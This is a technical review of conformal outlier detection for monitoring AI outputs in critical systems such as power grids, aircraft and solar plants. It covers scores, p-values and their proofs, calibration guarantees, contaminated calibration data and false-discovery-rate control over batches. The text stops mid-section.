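# Conformal outlier detection for real-time monitoring of AI outputs in critical systems

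## What is being monitored and what counts as an alarm

Conformal outlier detection is a statistical method for deciding whether a new observation fits a record of past ones. To monitor an AI component, it compares each new output with outputs from normal operation and raises an alarm when the new one ranks among the most unusual. The operator chooses in advance how often the alarm may go off when nothing is wrong. The method belongs to conformal inference, a family of techniques that attach error rates to the results of almost any model, regardless of how it works internally. This makes it attractive for power grids, aircraft and factories, where AI components now forecast, estimate and advise, and where a bad output can cause physical damage.

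*GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) simulates a rural distribution feeder, the part of a power grid that carries electricity from a substation to its customers. Three AI agents run the feeder. A forecaster predicts demand and renewable output, a state estimator works out the voltage at each node (or "bus"), and a dispatcher, here a small language model, reads both results. Every 15 minutes the dispatcher sends setpoints that specify how fast the batteries in each zone should charge or discharge and how much wind and solar output to cut. Voltage has to stay within 5% of its nominal value. In one run the researchers planted a unit error in the dispatcher's message, and the highest voltage rose to 6.7% above nominal, with seven buses over the limit. Every measurement was sound and no agent reported an error. A monitor placed between the dispatcher and the equipment must accept or flag each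 setpoint before it takes effect. The monitor in *GridAnchor* took about 9 milliseconds, including repairing the setpoint, and kept the highest voltage at the same step to 4.3% above nominal.

Real control rooms mostly keep a person in that position. 张, 张 and 张 (2026), in *电网调度效率提升三倍，供电能力提升近两成 迎峰度夏，杭州来了位AI调度员*, describe an "AI dispatcher" at Hangzhou's grid company that drafts plans for relieving overloaded equipment, while human dispatchers issue the orders. But AI systems are becoming more autonomous. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) traces a move from models that only forecast or optimize to language-model agents that call external solvers and coordinate work over many steps. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that uneven outputs and outputs that nobody can audit are keeping utilities from using AI more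 widely.

### Inputs, internal signals and outputs

A monitor can check a model's inputs, internal signals or outputs. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) combined several such checks on a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One check compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the approach path the system was designed for. Another compared the brightness, saturation, entropy and edges of each image with those of the training images. Both ran before the network processed the image. A third ran afterwards because it used signals from the network's last internal layer.

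Without a monitor, the network erred on about 20% of 2,212 test images. The three checks together filtered out roughly half of those errors. Their individual gains nearly added up to the combined gain, so they were mostly catching different errors. However, the checks also rejected correct results on 31% of all the images.

The main reason to monitor outputs is that a faulty sensor, a stale file or a badly trained network can do harm through the dispatcher only by way of the setpoint it sends. Once the equipment has acted on that setpoint, it is too late to prevent the action, which can then only be undone. Checks further upstream can also miss the fault, as they would have missed the planted unit error. Of 257 episodes in which Bahi and Masrur corrupted the forecaster or the estimator, only 3 led to an unsafe action. Most of the unsafe actions began with the dispatcher itself.

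Monitoring outputs alone would still be a poor plan. When Dario and colleagues added heavy noise to the runway images, the network failed on 82% of them, and the check on internal signals caught only about 6% of those failures. The image check caught them all, but by rejecting every image. Judging an output also requires context, since charging batteries at full power is routine at noon on a sunny day and odd at midnight. Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, therefore feed their monitor the model's inputs and outputs and, where engineers can install probes, its internal states. A separate controller then combines the model's output with the monitor's result into what they call the "safe output".

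### Unusual, wrong, unsafe, shifted

A conformal monitor raises alarms on unusual outputs, so its usefulness to operators depends on how much these overlap with the dangerous outputs they want to catch.

An output is *unusual* if it is unlike the normal outputs on record. It is *wrong* if it differs from the correct answer by more than a stated tolerance, and *unsafe* if acting on it would take the equipment outside its limits. A *distribution shift* is a lasting change in the source of the data, and it is a property of a whole stream of outputs. Each of these can occur without the others.

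Some outputs are unusual but not wrong. Many of the disturbances that Bahi and Masrur planted were short and too small to exceed their tolerances (for power, 10% of a device's rating). One detector in their comparison recomputes each agent's answer several times and flags disagreement. With its threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, all of its false alarms were on messages that had been altered in this way but were still correct.

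An output can also be wrong but look ordinary. Without any tampering, the forecaster missed the load at individual buses by more than the tolerance in about 0.5% of its predictions. An error at one bus barely shows in the measurements taken at that moment, and the monitor flagged only 27% of these errors. Few of these errors are likely to endanger the feeder, judging by the 3 episodes in 257.

An output can be unsafe without being wrong or unusual. Suppose a feeder has too little storage, and too little generation that the dispatcher can switch off, to cope with windy afternoons. The dispatcher does everything available and the voltage still leaves its band. Under Bahi and Masrur's definitions this is not an error, because an action that breaks the voltage limit counts as one only if an expert controller could have kept the voltage within the band in the same state. If windy afternoons are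 common, the record of normal operation contains many of them, so the output is not unusual either. A conformal monitor will accept it, because "normal" here means whatever went into the record.

Finally, a shift can happen without a single bad output. Suppose households along the feeder install heat pumps. Evening demand settles in the upper half of its old range, the forecasts follow it correctly and the voltages stay in band. Each evening looks normal on its own, but a full month of evenings in the upper half of the range is unusual.

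In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested how closely unusual inputs match the errors of image classifiers. They imagined a perfect novelty detector, which rejects every image from outside the training distribution and accepts every image from inside it, and measured how many of the classifier's errors it would catch. Such a detector does best when the unfamiliar images show kinds of object that the classifier never learned, since the classifier must then be wrong on all of them. Even in this case, it missed over 7% of the errors in more than half of the experiments, because those errors fell on familiar images. Classifiers can also be right on unusual images. One network still classified 80% of images correctly after the researchers had visibly brightened them. These results concern unusual inputs. A score computed from outputs may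 track errors more closely, but only if it is designed to do so.

Whether wrong predictions are unsafe also depends on how long they continue. Kaakai and Raffi argue that in a well-engineered system no single component failure leads directly to a hazard, so one wrong prediction in a hundred may be tolerable. A model that keeps failing is more worrying, because each further step is another chance for a second fault to coincide with it. This argument holds only where engineers have removed all single points of failure. In the simulated feeder, one bad message was enough to push seven buses over the limit, so a dispatcher with no check behind it was a single point of failure.

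### Errors and delays

A *false alarm* is an alarm raised while outputs are still normal. A *missed detection* is a real anomaly that raises no alarm, and *power* is the share of real anomalies that the monitor detects. A correct output is not always "normal" in this sense. Dario and colleagues count every rejection of a correct result against the monitor, but a conformal guarantee covers only alarms on outputs that come from the same source as the record. A correct output from an unfamiliar situation can therefore set off the alarm without violating the guarantee.

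A monitor with high power can still raise many false alarms. Kaakai and Raffi built a monitor for an AI system that inspects welds at a Renault plant, and an independent laboratory tested it on 11,000 images. The monitor detected 99% of the images that were too dark, but about one in five of its alarms for darkness was false. The share of false alarms is much higher when faults are rare. If one output in a thousand is faulty, a monitor with 80% power and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 80 of the 100 faults in 100,000 outputs and raises 999 false alarms, so about 93% of its alarms are false. This is why *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with partners in six other countries, tells operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true ones. It also warns that alarm errors distract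 operators and can lead to further human error.

*Detection delay* is the number of outputs, or the time, between the start of a problem and the alarm. *Computation time* is how long the monitor takes to process one output. On the simulated feeder, if a fault begins with one setpoint and the alarm comes two setpoints later, the detection delay is 30 minutes, although each check takes only 9 milliseconds. A score that separates faults more sharply would shorten the delay, as would a rule that needs less evidence to raise an alarm, but a faster processor would not. Requiring less evidence usually means more false alarms.

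### When past outputs are a fair yardstick

The guarantee on the false-alarm rate assumes that new data are *exchangeable* with the *calibration set*, which contains held-out records of normal operation. Exchangeable means that every ordering of the combined data is equally likely.

Suppose we have anomaly scores for 100 normal outputs, with higher scores for stranger outputs. We shuffle the scores, put 99 in the calibration set and treat the last as new. The new score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 5% chance of being among the top five. If we raise an alarm whenever that happens, the false-alarm rate is 5%. This holds whatever the scores measure and however they are distributed. The scores don't have to be independent, as long as every ordering of them is equally likely.

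Hourly grid load breaks the assumption because its order carries a lot of information. Demand is low at three in the morning and high at six in the evening, and each hour resembles the one before. If an engineer calibrates on night hours and uses the load itself as the score, the alarm will go off every evening on a healthy grid. Calibrating on a whole year brings the average alarm rate closer to its target, but the false alarms cluster in the hours and seasons of peak demand. Even a year of data is not enough in a hot summer, when record loads exceed everything in the calibration set. 张 and colleagues report that load in Hangzhou had set three all-time records by early August 2026, reaching 24.85 gigawatts.

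Scoring the forecast's error instead of the load removes much of the daily pattern, though errors may still be larger during a heat wave. Exchangeability can also fail within a fault. When Bahi and Masrur set a 5% false-alarm rate, correct values that shared a time step with a corrupted one set off the alarm about 17% of the time, because values at the same step are physically linked. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, point to a growing number of methods that relax the exchangeability assumption, some exactly and some approximately.

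### What the conformal layer adds

Most anomaly detectors produce a score and leave the engineer to guess the alarm threshold. A conformal layer sets a threshold whose false-alarm rate is known, given exchangeability. In the grid study, a standard test for bad data, with a threshold that assumes Gaussian noise, raised false alarms on 0.9% of normal values when its nominal level was 5%. A threshold stricter than the engineer intended raises fewer false alarms but also misses more faults.

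The layer adds no new ability to find faults. Hennhöfer and colleagues say that the guarantee comes from the calibration procedure, while power depends on the detector. If a detector gives every output a random number and is calibrated at 5%, it meets the guarantee by raising false alarms on 5% of normal outputs, but it detects only 5% of the faults. Real detectors also differ in power. Two in the grid study came within 0.1 percentage points of a 5% false-alarm target, but at a 1% false-alarm rate, one detected 49% of the corrupted messages and the other 81%.

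A complete monitor is a chain of four steps:

1. A score measures how strange an output is in its context.
2. A p-value restates that score as a rank among the calibration scores, with small values for unusual outputs.
3. An alarm rule turns one p-value, or a long run of them, into a decision to raise an alarm or stay silent.
4. A response follows, such as holding the setpoint, querying the dispatcher again, calling an operator or switching to a *fallback*, a simpler and trusted controller.

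## From an AI output to a conformal p-value

The choice of score comes first because calibration cannot make up for a weak score. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) call this choice "the single most important decision" in applying conformal methods.

### Anomaly scores and what they miss

A *prediction residual* is the difference between a value and a model's prediction of it. If the forecaster predicts a load of 4.0 megawatts and the meter reads 4.6, the residual is 0.6 megawatts. This measures error directly, but calculating it this way requires a true value. The true load for tomorrow's forecast isn't known until tomorrow, and a setpoint has no true value. A monitor that must decide before the output takes effect can instead compare the output with current measurements and a physical model, as Bahi and Masrur do on their simulated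 feeder. For one residual, they compare the power measured at the substation with the total implied by the forecasts plus losses. For another, they calculate the voltages that a proposed setpoint would produce and measure how far those voltages fall outside the permitted band.

Residuals of this kind miss errors that don't produce a contradiction. If the forecaster puts one village's load a megawatt too high and the next village's a megawatt too low, the total still balances, and only the voltages can reveal the mistake. Residuals also need scaling, because an error large for a quiet bus may be routine at a busy one. Bahi and Masrur divide each residual by its typical size on clean data.

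*Reconstruction error* is a score that does not need a true value. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and rebuilds the input from them. If engineers train it only on normal outputs, it should rebuild normal outputs well and anomalies badly, so the difference between the original and the copy can serve as the score. But in *Risk-Based Thresholding for Reliable Anomaly Detection in Concentrated Solar Power Plants*, Estievenart, Patra and Ben Taieb (2025) found, using thermal images of solar receivers, that autoencoders sometimes rebuild anomalies well too.

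Estievenart and colleagues also point out that prediction error can be misleading when there are two kinds of normal. Suppose a battery normally either sits idle or charges at 100 kilowatts, and a model predicts 100. The error is 100 if the battery is idle, which is normal, but only 40 if it is stuck at 60, which is not. They therefore trained a network to estimate how probable each image is, given the 30 images before it, and used improbability as the score. At their two plants, a random anomalous image scored higher than a random normal one about 94% and 92% of the time, compared with 86% and 82% for an earlier method that used the error of a forecast image.

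A *distance* score measures how far a new output lies from the most similar normal ones. Such scores are easy to build and to update with new data, but the same distance can be normal in one place and abnormal in another. A ship 200 metres off the usual track is unremarkable in open sea but worrying in a harbour, where ships keep much closer to each other's tracks. Because the record contains many large distances from the open sea, the harbour deviation passes as normal. Laxhammar and Falkman (2012), in *Online Detection of Anomalous Sub-trajectories*, address this by comparing how crowded the area around a track is with how crowded the areas around its neighbours are. They also score every stretch of a voyage separately and keep the highest score, because averaging over the whole voyage would hide a short detour.

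Distance and reconstruction error both miss an output that would be normal at another time, unless the score includes the context. For example, if the dispatcher resends its message from an hour ago, every number in it was sent by a healthy dispatcher. Bahi and Masrur's monitor uses the current measurements and the previous step's values as context, but it still missed most messages that were stale but internally consistent.

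Finally, a monitor can score *disagreement* among several forecasters, or among several answers from one language model. This works when uncertainty makes the outputs differ, but not when they share a mistake. In the grid study, five forecasters trained on the same data tended to make the same errors, and the disagreement score flagged only 19% of the load forecasts that were wrong for reasons other than tampering. The repeated runs also take time, about 100 milliseconds per step compared with 2 for an autoencoder.

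Engineers often compare scores by AUROC, the share of anomaly–normal pairs in which the anomaly scores higher. AUROC can be a poor guide because a monitor with a low false-alarm rate uses only the extreme top of the score range. In *Beyond Validity*, Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) constructed two artificial scores that both have an AUROC of 0.9. At a 1% false-alarm rate, their formulas imply that one detects about 9% of anomalies and the other about 60%. It is therefore better to compare scores at the false-alarm rate the monitor will use, but this requires labelled anomalies, which are scarce. A thesis on *the efficiency of conformal predictors for anomaly detection* proposes criteria, based on average p-values, that do not require labelled anomalies.

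### The p-value and its proof

*Sequential Conformal Anomaly Detection in trajectories based on Hausdorff distance* (Laxhammar and Falkman, 2011) presented an early conformal detector, which scored the tracks of moving objects by their distance to their nearest neighbours. Its general algorithm rescores every past example whenever a new one arrives, which is slow if a large network computes the scores. In 2015, Laxhammar and Falkman published an "inductive" version that scores each past example only once.

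This approach, usually called *split conformal*, is now standard. Engineers split the record of normal operation into two parts, train the score on one, and keep the other, with n outputs, as the calibration set. The two parts must not overlap, because a network fits its training data more closely than other data. Training outputs therefore get unusually low scores, and a normal new output would look strange beside them.

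The p-value of a new output is then

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the new score) / (n + 1)

Suppose 4 of 999 calibration scores are at least as large as the new output's score. Then p = (1 + 4)/1000 = 0.005. A monitor set to raise an alarm at p ≤ 0.01 would raise one, but a monitor set to 0.001 would not. At most 0.5% of normal outputs would get a p-value this small. This is different from the probability that the output is normal, which also depends on how common faults are.

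The smallest possible p-value is 1/1000 = 0.001, which occurs when the new score exceeds all 999 recorded scores. A setpoint slightly stranger than anything on record and a setpoint wrong by a factor of a thousand both get 0.001. An operator who wants a false-alarm rate below 0.1% needs more records, because with 999 the alarm could never go off.

The proof that a normal output gets p ≤ α with probability at most α extends the earlier example of 100 shuffled scores to any n and α, and to tied scores:

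1. Take the n calibration scores together with the score of a new, normal output, and assume that they are exchangeable. Suppose for now that no two scores are equal.
2. Let R be the rank of the new score, counting from the largest. Since every ordering is equally likely, R takes each of the values 1, 2, ..., n + 1 with probability 1/(n + 1).
3. Exactly R − 1 calibration scores are larger than the new one, so p = R/(n + 1).
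4. Therefore p ≤ α exactly when R ≤ α(n + 1). The number of ranks that satisfy this is α(n + 1), rounded down. Dividing by n + 1 gives a probability of at most α.
5. If some scores are equal, break the ties at random to define R. The formula for p counts every tied calibration score as if it were larger, so p is at least R/(n + 1). Ties can therefore only make an alarm less likely.

With n = 999 and α = 0.01, ten of the 1,000 possible ranks trigger the alarm, so the probability of a false alarm is exactly 1% if there are no ties. When α(n + 1) is not a whole number, rounding lowers this probability below α by less than 1/(n + 1).

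The "1 +" in the numerator counts the new output. Without it, an output that scored higher than all 19 calibration runs would get p = 0, even though a normal run has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring highest among the 20. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which monitors robots for failures, omits this correction and therefore treats its error level as approximate.

The correction matters most when data are scarce. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) calibrates its monitors at α = 0.05 using the highest score from each of just 19 successful runs. Since 1/(19 + 1) = 0.05, a monitor raises an alarm only when a score exceeds all 19 of these. Using one score per run is sensible because consecutive moments within a run resemble each other and are not exchangeable, whereas whole runs may be. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator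 Failures* (2026) also calibrates on whole runs, in its case of a two-armed robot, but warns that hardware wear and sensor drift can break the exchangeability assumption over a long deployment.

The guarantee also allows a second check after the alarm. In *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026), a vision-language model filters the anomalies flagged by a conformal threshold, discarding those that do not threaten the robot's task. Such a filter can only cancel alarms, so the bound on false alarms still holds, but any real failure it discards reduces the monitor's power.

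### The false-alarm rate of one installed monitor

The proof treats both the new output and the calibration set as random, so its guarantee holds only on average over many monitors, each with its own calibration set. An operator has only one monitor, and its false-alarm rate may be above or below α.

With 999 calibration scores and α = 0.01, the alarm goes off when a new score exceeds a threshold equal to the tenth-largest calibration score. The monitor's true false-alarm rate is the share of all normal outputs that score above this threshold. If the calibration set happens to contain too few of the more unusual normal outputs, the threshold is too low and the false-alarm rate is too high.

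The size of this effect does not depend on the score. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact distribution of a monitor's true false-alarm rate for independent records and a continuous score. Here it is Beta(10, 990), with a mean of 0.010 and a standard deviation of about 0.003. About nine monitors in ten have a true rate between 0.5% and 1.6%, and about 7% of monitors exceed 1.5%. The simulated feeder's dispatcher sends 35,040 setpoints a year. If one p-value per setpoint met these assumptions, monitors would raise an average of 350 false alarms a year, but individual monitors would commonly raise between about 190 and 550.

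Small calibration sets make this much worse. For a monitor calibrated on 19 runs at 5%, the same result gives a 14% chance that the true rate is above 10%. The relative spread is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of nα, the expected number of calibration scores beyond the threshold. At α = 0.01, reducing the standard deviation to a tenth of the mean takes about 10,000 calibration records.

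Bates and colleagues correct the p-values to protect the individual operator. With their *calibration-conditional* p-values, for at least 90% of calibration sets, the true false-alarm rate is at most α, whichever α the operator chooses. The correction uses the true share of normal outputs that lie beyond each calibration score. These shares are unknown, but for independent records they have the same joint distribution as sorted random numbers between 0 and 1. Bates and colleagues use this distribution to compute a ceiling for each rank such that, with 90% probability, all the shares are below their ceilings. They then replace each p-value with the ceiling for its rank.

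The corrected p-values are larger. With 1,000 calibration scores, one version of the correction raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046, and a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038. In the worked example above, 0.005 becomes just over 0.010, so a monitor set to 1% no longer raises an alarm. Only outputs with an original p-value of 0.004 or less have a corrected value below 0.01.

The loss of power depends on how far the anomalies stand out. Bates and colleagues used a rule that limits the share of false alarms among all alarms to 20%, and tested it on several public data sets. The correction lowered power only from 98.1% to 98.0% on the space shuttle data, but from 68% to 61% on credit card fraud and from 42% to 10% on a set of digits.

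In simulations by Hennhöfer and Preisach, the correction reduced power much less when there was more calibration data. Average power fell from 56% to 0.1% with 1,000 calibration scores, but only from 61% to 48% with 5,000. But the correction also made monitors less likely to exceed their target share of false alarms. With 1,000 scores, 31% of the uncorrected monitors exceeded it, compared with at most 2% of the corrected ones.

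An operator who needs only one fixed threshold can use the Beta distribution instead of the full correction. The full correction covers every α at once because, when many outputs are judged together, the cutoff depends on the data. If the monitor with 999 calibration scores raises an alarm only at p ≤ 0.006, its true false-alarm rate follows a Beta(6, 994) distribution and is below 1% for about 93% of calibration sets. The output with p = 0.005 still triggers the alarm.

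### Separate calibration for each class of output

The false alarm rate can also differ between types of output. Suppose the calibration set contains 900 forecasts and 99 dispatch messages, and normal dispatch messages tend to score higher. If the ten largest scores all come from dispatch messages, a 1% monitor will raise false alarms on about 10% of normal dispatch messages and almost never on a forecast. The overall rate is still 1%, but the dispatcher's operators will soon stop trusting the alarm, and faulty forecasts will rarely set it off.

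The remedy is to give each class its own calibration set and rank each new output only within its class. This is called *Mondrian* calibration, after the painter's grids of coloured rectangles. The rank argument then applies to each class separately, so the false-alarm rate is at most α in each class. Bahi and Masrur use six classes: forecasts of load, forecasts of renewable output, voltage estimates, storage setpoints, curtailment setpoints, and the dispatcher's statements about what its action will do. They also take calibration days from every four-week block of the year, so that each class's calibration set covers all seasons.

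Engineers can define classes by operating condition as well as by output type. A solar receiver is cool while it preheats, but the same temperature during power production may mean a failure. Engineers could calibrate the two phases separately, as long as they can tell which phase the plant is in without relying on the output being tested.

Each additional class leaves fewer calibration scores for the others. If six classes share 999 scores equally, each has about 166, and the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to 0.006. A monitor with a 0.5% alarm threshold could then never raise an alarm. Each class's false-alarm rate also varies more from one calibration set to the next. It therefore makes sense to separate only the classes whose normal scores differ and to pool the rest.

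### Undetected faults in the calibration set

So far the calibration set has contained only normal outputs, but real operating logs usually contain some unnoticed faults. These mostly reduce the number of alarms, because faults tend to have high scores, which make new outputs look less unusual by comparison. If 10 of 999 calibration records are faults with very high scores, any new fault that scores below them has a p-value of at least 0.011, so a monitor with a 1% threshold will miss it.

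Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, measured how many detections are lost to contaminated calibration data on six image data sets. With 5% of the calibration set contaminated, the false-alarm rate fell to 0.4%, below the 1% target. The method would have detected almost twice as many anomalies with a clean calibration set.

In most cases, the danger of a contaminated calibration record is missed faults. Contamination can also raise the false-alarm rate if the faults score lower than normal outputs, for example because the score is badly suited to them, but the increase is small. Bashari and colleagues derive a bound on the false-alarm rate that depends on how many calibration records are faults and how high they score. In the worst case, with 99 low-scoring faults among 999 records, the bound is about 1.1% for a monitor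 set to a 1% false-alarm rate. It assumes that the remaining records are normal and come from the same source as new normal outputs.

Deleting the highest scores to remove contamination breaks the guarantee, because some of those scores belong to normal outputs that happened to be strange. Without them, the remaining scores make normal operation look more uniform than it is. When Bashari and colleagues deleted the top 5% of scores from sets with 5% contamination, the false-alarm rate rose to 3.6%, against a target of 1%.

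In their alternative, *Label-Trim*, people inspect the highest-scoring records and remove only the confirmed faults. With 50 inspections and 3% contamination, the false-alarm rate was 1.0% and power came within about 2% of what a clean set would achieve. If the same 50 inspections are used on randomly chosen records, and only the normal ones are kept for calibration, no alarm can go off at this significance level, because the smallest possible p-value with at most 50 scores is about 0.02.

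The proof for Label-Trim covers at most α(n + 1) inspections, which is ten for a monitor with α = 1% and n = 999 records. In one experiment in the Label-Trim paper, the method also kept the false-alarm rate under control beyond that limit.

The same issue arises when a monitor adds new outputs to its record as it runs. Adding every output lets faults into the record, while adding only those that raised no alarm leaves out strange but normal outputs, much as deleting the top scores does. Laxhammar and Falkman suggest a compromise in which a person checks each alarm and the monitor adds everything except the confirmed anomalies. Faults that raise no alarm still enter the record, but the person has to check only the alarms.

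### Setting a threshold at two solar plants

Estievenart and colleagues studied threshold-setting in the field at two solar tower plants. Mirrors on the ground concentrate sunlight on a receiver at the top of a tower, where molten salt flows through tubes and absorbs the heat. The tubes can clog, deform or corrode. Infrared cameras photograph the receiver every one to five minutes, producing far more images than people can inspect. Turning a score into an alarm is the same problem here as in monitoring AI outputs, although this monitor checks the plant itself.

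The method uses two thresholds instead of one. An image that scores below the lower threshold counts as normal, one that scores above the upper threshold counts as an anomaly, and anything in between goes to an expert. To choose the thresholds, the method tests many candidate pairs on a small set of labelled images. A pair qualifies only if the test rejects the hypothesis that its false-alarm rate exceeds 10%, after a correction for the number of pairs. The method then uses the qualifying pair with the lowest sum of the rates of missed anomalies, false alarms and referrals to the expert.

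This procedure's guarantee resembles the calibration-conditional one, although the procedure does not use conformal p-values. With at least 90% probability over the labelled images, the chosen thresholds have a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. The same procedure can limit other measures of error, so it is related to conformal risk control. The more common approach of picking the threshold with the best accuracy on a validation set gives no guarantee for later data.

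The researchers ran the method on five months of data from one plant and six months from the other. The false-alarm rate stayed under control at both, and few images went to the expert. A scoring model trained at one plant did worse at the other, and training on data from both brought no improvement. This suggests that each site needs its own model and calibration.

These results are better evidence than the theorem, whose assumptions the study did not fully meet. The researchers used the same labelled images to decide when to stop training and to set the thresholds, but the guarantee requires setting thresholds on images that played no part in training. Images taken minutes apart are also far from independent. A 10% limit is loose for a plant that records 12 to 60 images an hour, since it permits one to six false alarms an hour during normal operation.

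## Controlling false alarms over a long stream of outputs

A false-alarm rate that seems low for one output can still produce too many false alarms over a long stream. An AI component that produces one output per second produces 86,400 a day, so a monitor that raises an alarm at p ≤ 0.001 will raise about 86 false alarms a day while nothing is wrong. To reduce that to one a month, the operator has to set the alarm threshold α to about 4 in 10 million. With n calibration records, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so the monitor can't raise any alarm at this threshold with fewer than about 2.6 million records, which is a month of outputs. At any output rate, limiting false alarms to one a month requires at least a month of normal records, and limiting them to one a year requires at least a year of records.

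Even with that many records, the false-alarm rate is uncertain. The alarm goes off only when a new score exceeds every score on record, so the rate depends on the single highest recorded score. The Beta distribution from the previous section implies that about one such monitor in seven would average more than two false alarms a month.

Rare faults also mean that most alarms are false, as in the earlier example. If one output in 10,000 is anomalous and the monitor detects 90% of these at α = 0.001, it catches about 8 anomalies a day and raises 86 false alarms, so only about 8% of its alarms are real. For 90% of alarms to be real, α would have to be about 1 in 100,000, even if the monitor still detected 90% of anomalies, and a stricter threshold usually makes it detect fewer.

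### Judging a batch of outputs together

The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the expected share of alarms that are false, counted as zero if there are no alarms. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe it as the share of investigation effort wasted. A 10% FDR allows ten false alarms if another 90 alarms are real, so it does not limit the total number of false alarms.

The standard way to control the FDR in a batch is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH). For a batch of m outputs and a target α, it works as follows:

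1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the k-th smallest p-value the limit αk/m.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is within its limit.
4. Raise an alarm for the k outputs with the smallest p-values. If no p-value is within its limit, raise none.

Take ten outputs and a 10% target. The five smallest p-values are:

| Rank k | p-value | Limit | Within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.01 | yes |
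| 2 | 0.013 | 0.02 | yes |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.03 | no |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.04 | yes |
| 5 | 0.210 | 0.05 | no |

The other five p-values are larger and also miss their limits. The largest rank within its limit is 4, so BH raises four alarms. The third output missed its own limit but still gets an alarm because the fourth p-value is within its limit. If all ten outputs were normal, a cutoff of 0.04 would flag 0.4 of them on average, which is 10% of four alarms. Stopping at the third output would require a cutoff of 0.034, which would flag 0.34 of them on average, or 11% of three alarms.

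Conformal p-values in a batch depend on the same calibration set, so they tend to be too small or too large together. Bates and colleagues proved that BH still controls the FDR under this dependence, provided the outputs are independent of each other. But this guarantee again holds only on average over calibration sets. Hennhöfer and Preisach paired eight public data sets with three detectors and gave each monitor 2,000 calibration records. For the median pair, 37% of calibration sets led to an FDR above the 10% target. Correcting the p-values to protect the individual operator reduced that share to at most 5% for every pair, but also cut median power from 10% to 0.7%.

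Hennhöfer and colleagues provide BH in *nonconform*, an open-source Python package for conformal anomaly detection. It works with detectors from scikit-learn and PyOD, as well as custom ones, and can calibrate a detector already in service without retraining it. The documentation warns against several PyOD detectors, including COPOD and ECOD, because their scoring rules change after training, which invalidates the p-values. In a demonstration on the space shuttle data, with 1,000 calibration records and a 20% target, 18% of alarms were false and power was 99%.

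One option in the package fits a smooth curve to the calibration scores, so an operator with fewer than 2.6 million records can still get p-values below 1/(n + 1). The p-values from this curve have no finite-sample guarantee, and the smallest ones come from a part of the curve where there are no calibration scores.

### Batches with too few anomalies

The shuttle data are an easy case, since good detectors separate almost all of their anomalies from normal records. Hennhöfer and Preisach show that BH can also fail to raise any alarm, sometimes for reasons that have nothing to do with the detector. BH can raise k alarms only if the smallest possible p-value is within the k-th limit:

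1/(n + 1) ≤ αk/m

They call this condition *rank feasibility*. With 1,000 calibration records, a batch of 1,000 and a 10% target, k must be at least 10, so the monitor raises either no alarms or at least ten.

Suppose the batch contains five anomalies and a perfect detector scores each of them above every normal output. All five get the smallest possible p-value, but BH still needs at least five normal outputs with very small p-values to reach the minimum. This happens mainly when the highest calibration score is unusually low, so power is only 0.031, and no detector can do better. With ten anomalies, the same detector finds all of them.

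Adding calibration records raises the highest achievable power in jumps. For the batch with five anomalies, that power is 2.4% with 1,100 records, 33% with 1,998 and 100% with 1,999, the smallest number of records at which five alarms are enough.

Whatever the batch size, the anomalies alone can trigger alarms only if n + 1 is at least 1/(α × the share of anomalies). For one anomaly in 10,000 and a 10% target, that means about 100,000 records. A component with one output per second produces that many in 28 hours, but the dispatcher on the simulated feeder, with a setpoint every 15 minutes, would need almost three years. An engineer can do this calculation before training any detector, but it requires a guess at how common anomalies are, and it can only rule a design out, not show that it will work.

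Whether BH flags an output also depends on what else is in the batch. In one simulation, Hennhöfer and Preisach kept an anomaly's p-value fixed and changed the outputs around it. BH detected the anomaly 75% of the time in a batch of 25, but only 45% in a batch of 250. When nine of the normal outputs in the larger batch were replaced with anomalies, the detection rate rose to 70%. Operators therefore have to fix the batches before looking at the p-values, since otherwise they could regroup the outputs until an alarm appeared or went away.

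### Why equal AUROC can hide unequal power

The two artificial scores from the previous section both have an AUROC of 0.9, but they have very different power under BH. Hennhöfer and Preisach tested both with 1,000 calibration records, a 10% target and batches of 1,000 outputs that included 50 anomalies. Power was 0.02% with one score and 49.5% with the other.

The gap comes from the ratio of an anomaly's chance of falling below the cutoff to a normal output's chance. When 5% of outputs are anomalous and the target is 10%, BH needs a ratio of about 181, assuming large batches and ignoring calibration error. With the first score, the ratio never exceeds nine at any cutoff. With the second, it keeps growing as the cutoff shrinks and passes 181 at a p-value of about 0.003, with about half of the anomalies below that value. If only one output in 10,000 were anomalous, the ratio would have to be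 about 90,000.

The same thing happens with real detectors. With 2,000 calibration records and batches of 100 containing five anomalies, one detector had an AUROC of 0.97 on a set of handwritten digits but a power of only 4%. Another had an AUROC of 0.87 on satellite data and a power of 34%. Across all 24 pairs of data set and detector, power had a rank correlation of 0.43 with AUROC and 0.92 with the share of anomalies that scored above 99.5% of normal records.

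The experiments also show when to improve the detector and when to collect more records. With 100 calibration records, the highest achievable power was 2.6%, so a better detector could have helped very little. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 records changed no pair's power by more than 3.3 percentage points, whereas changing the detector on one data set raised power from 3% to 25%.

### Spending an error budget on a stream

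BH can be applied only once the whole batch is available. That works for reviewing yesterday's forecasts, but a monitor has to accept or flag a setpoint before it takes effect.

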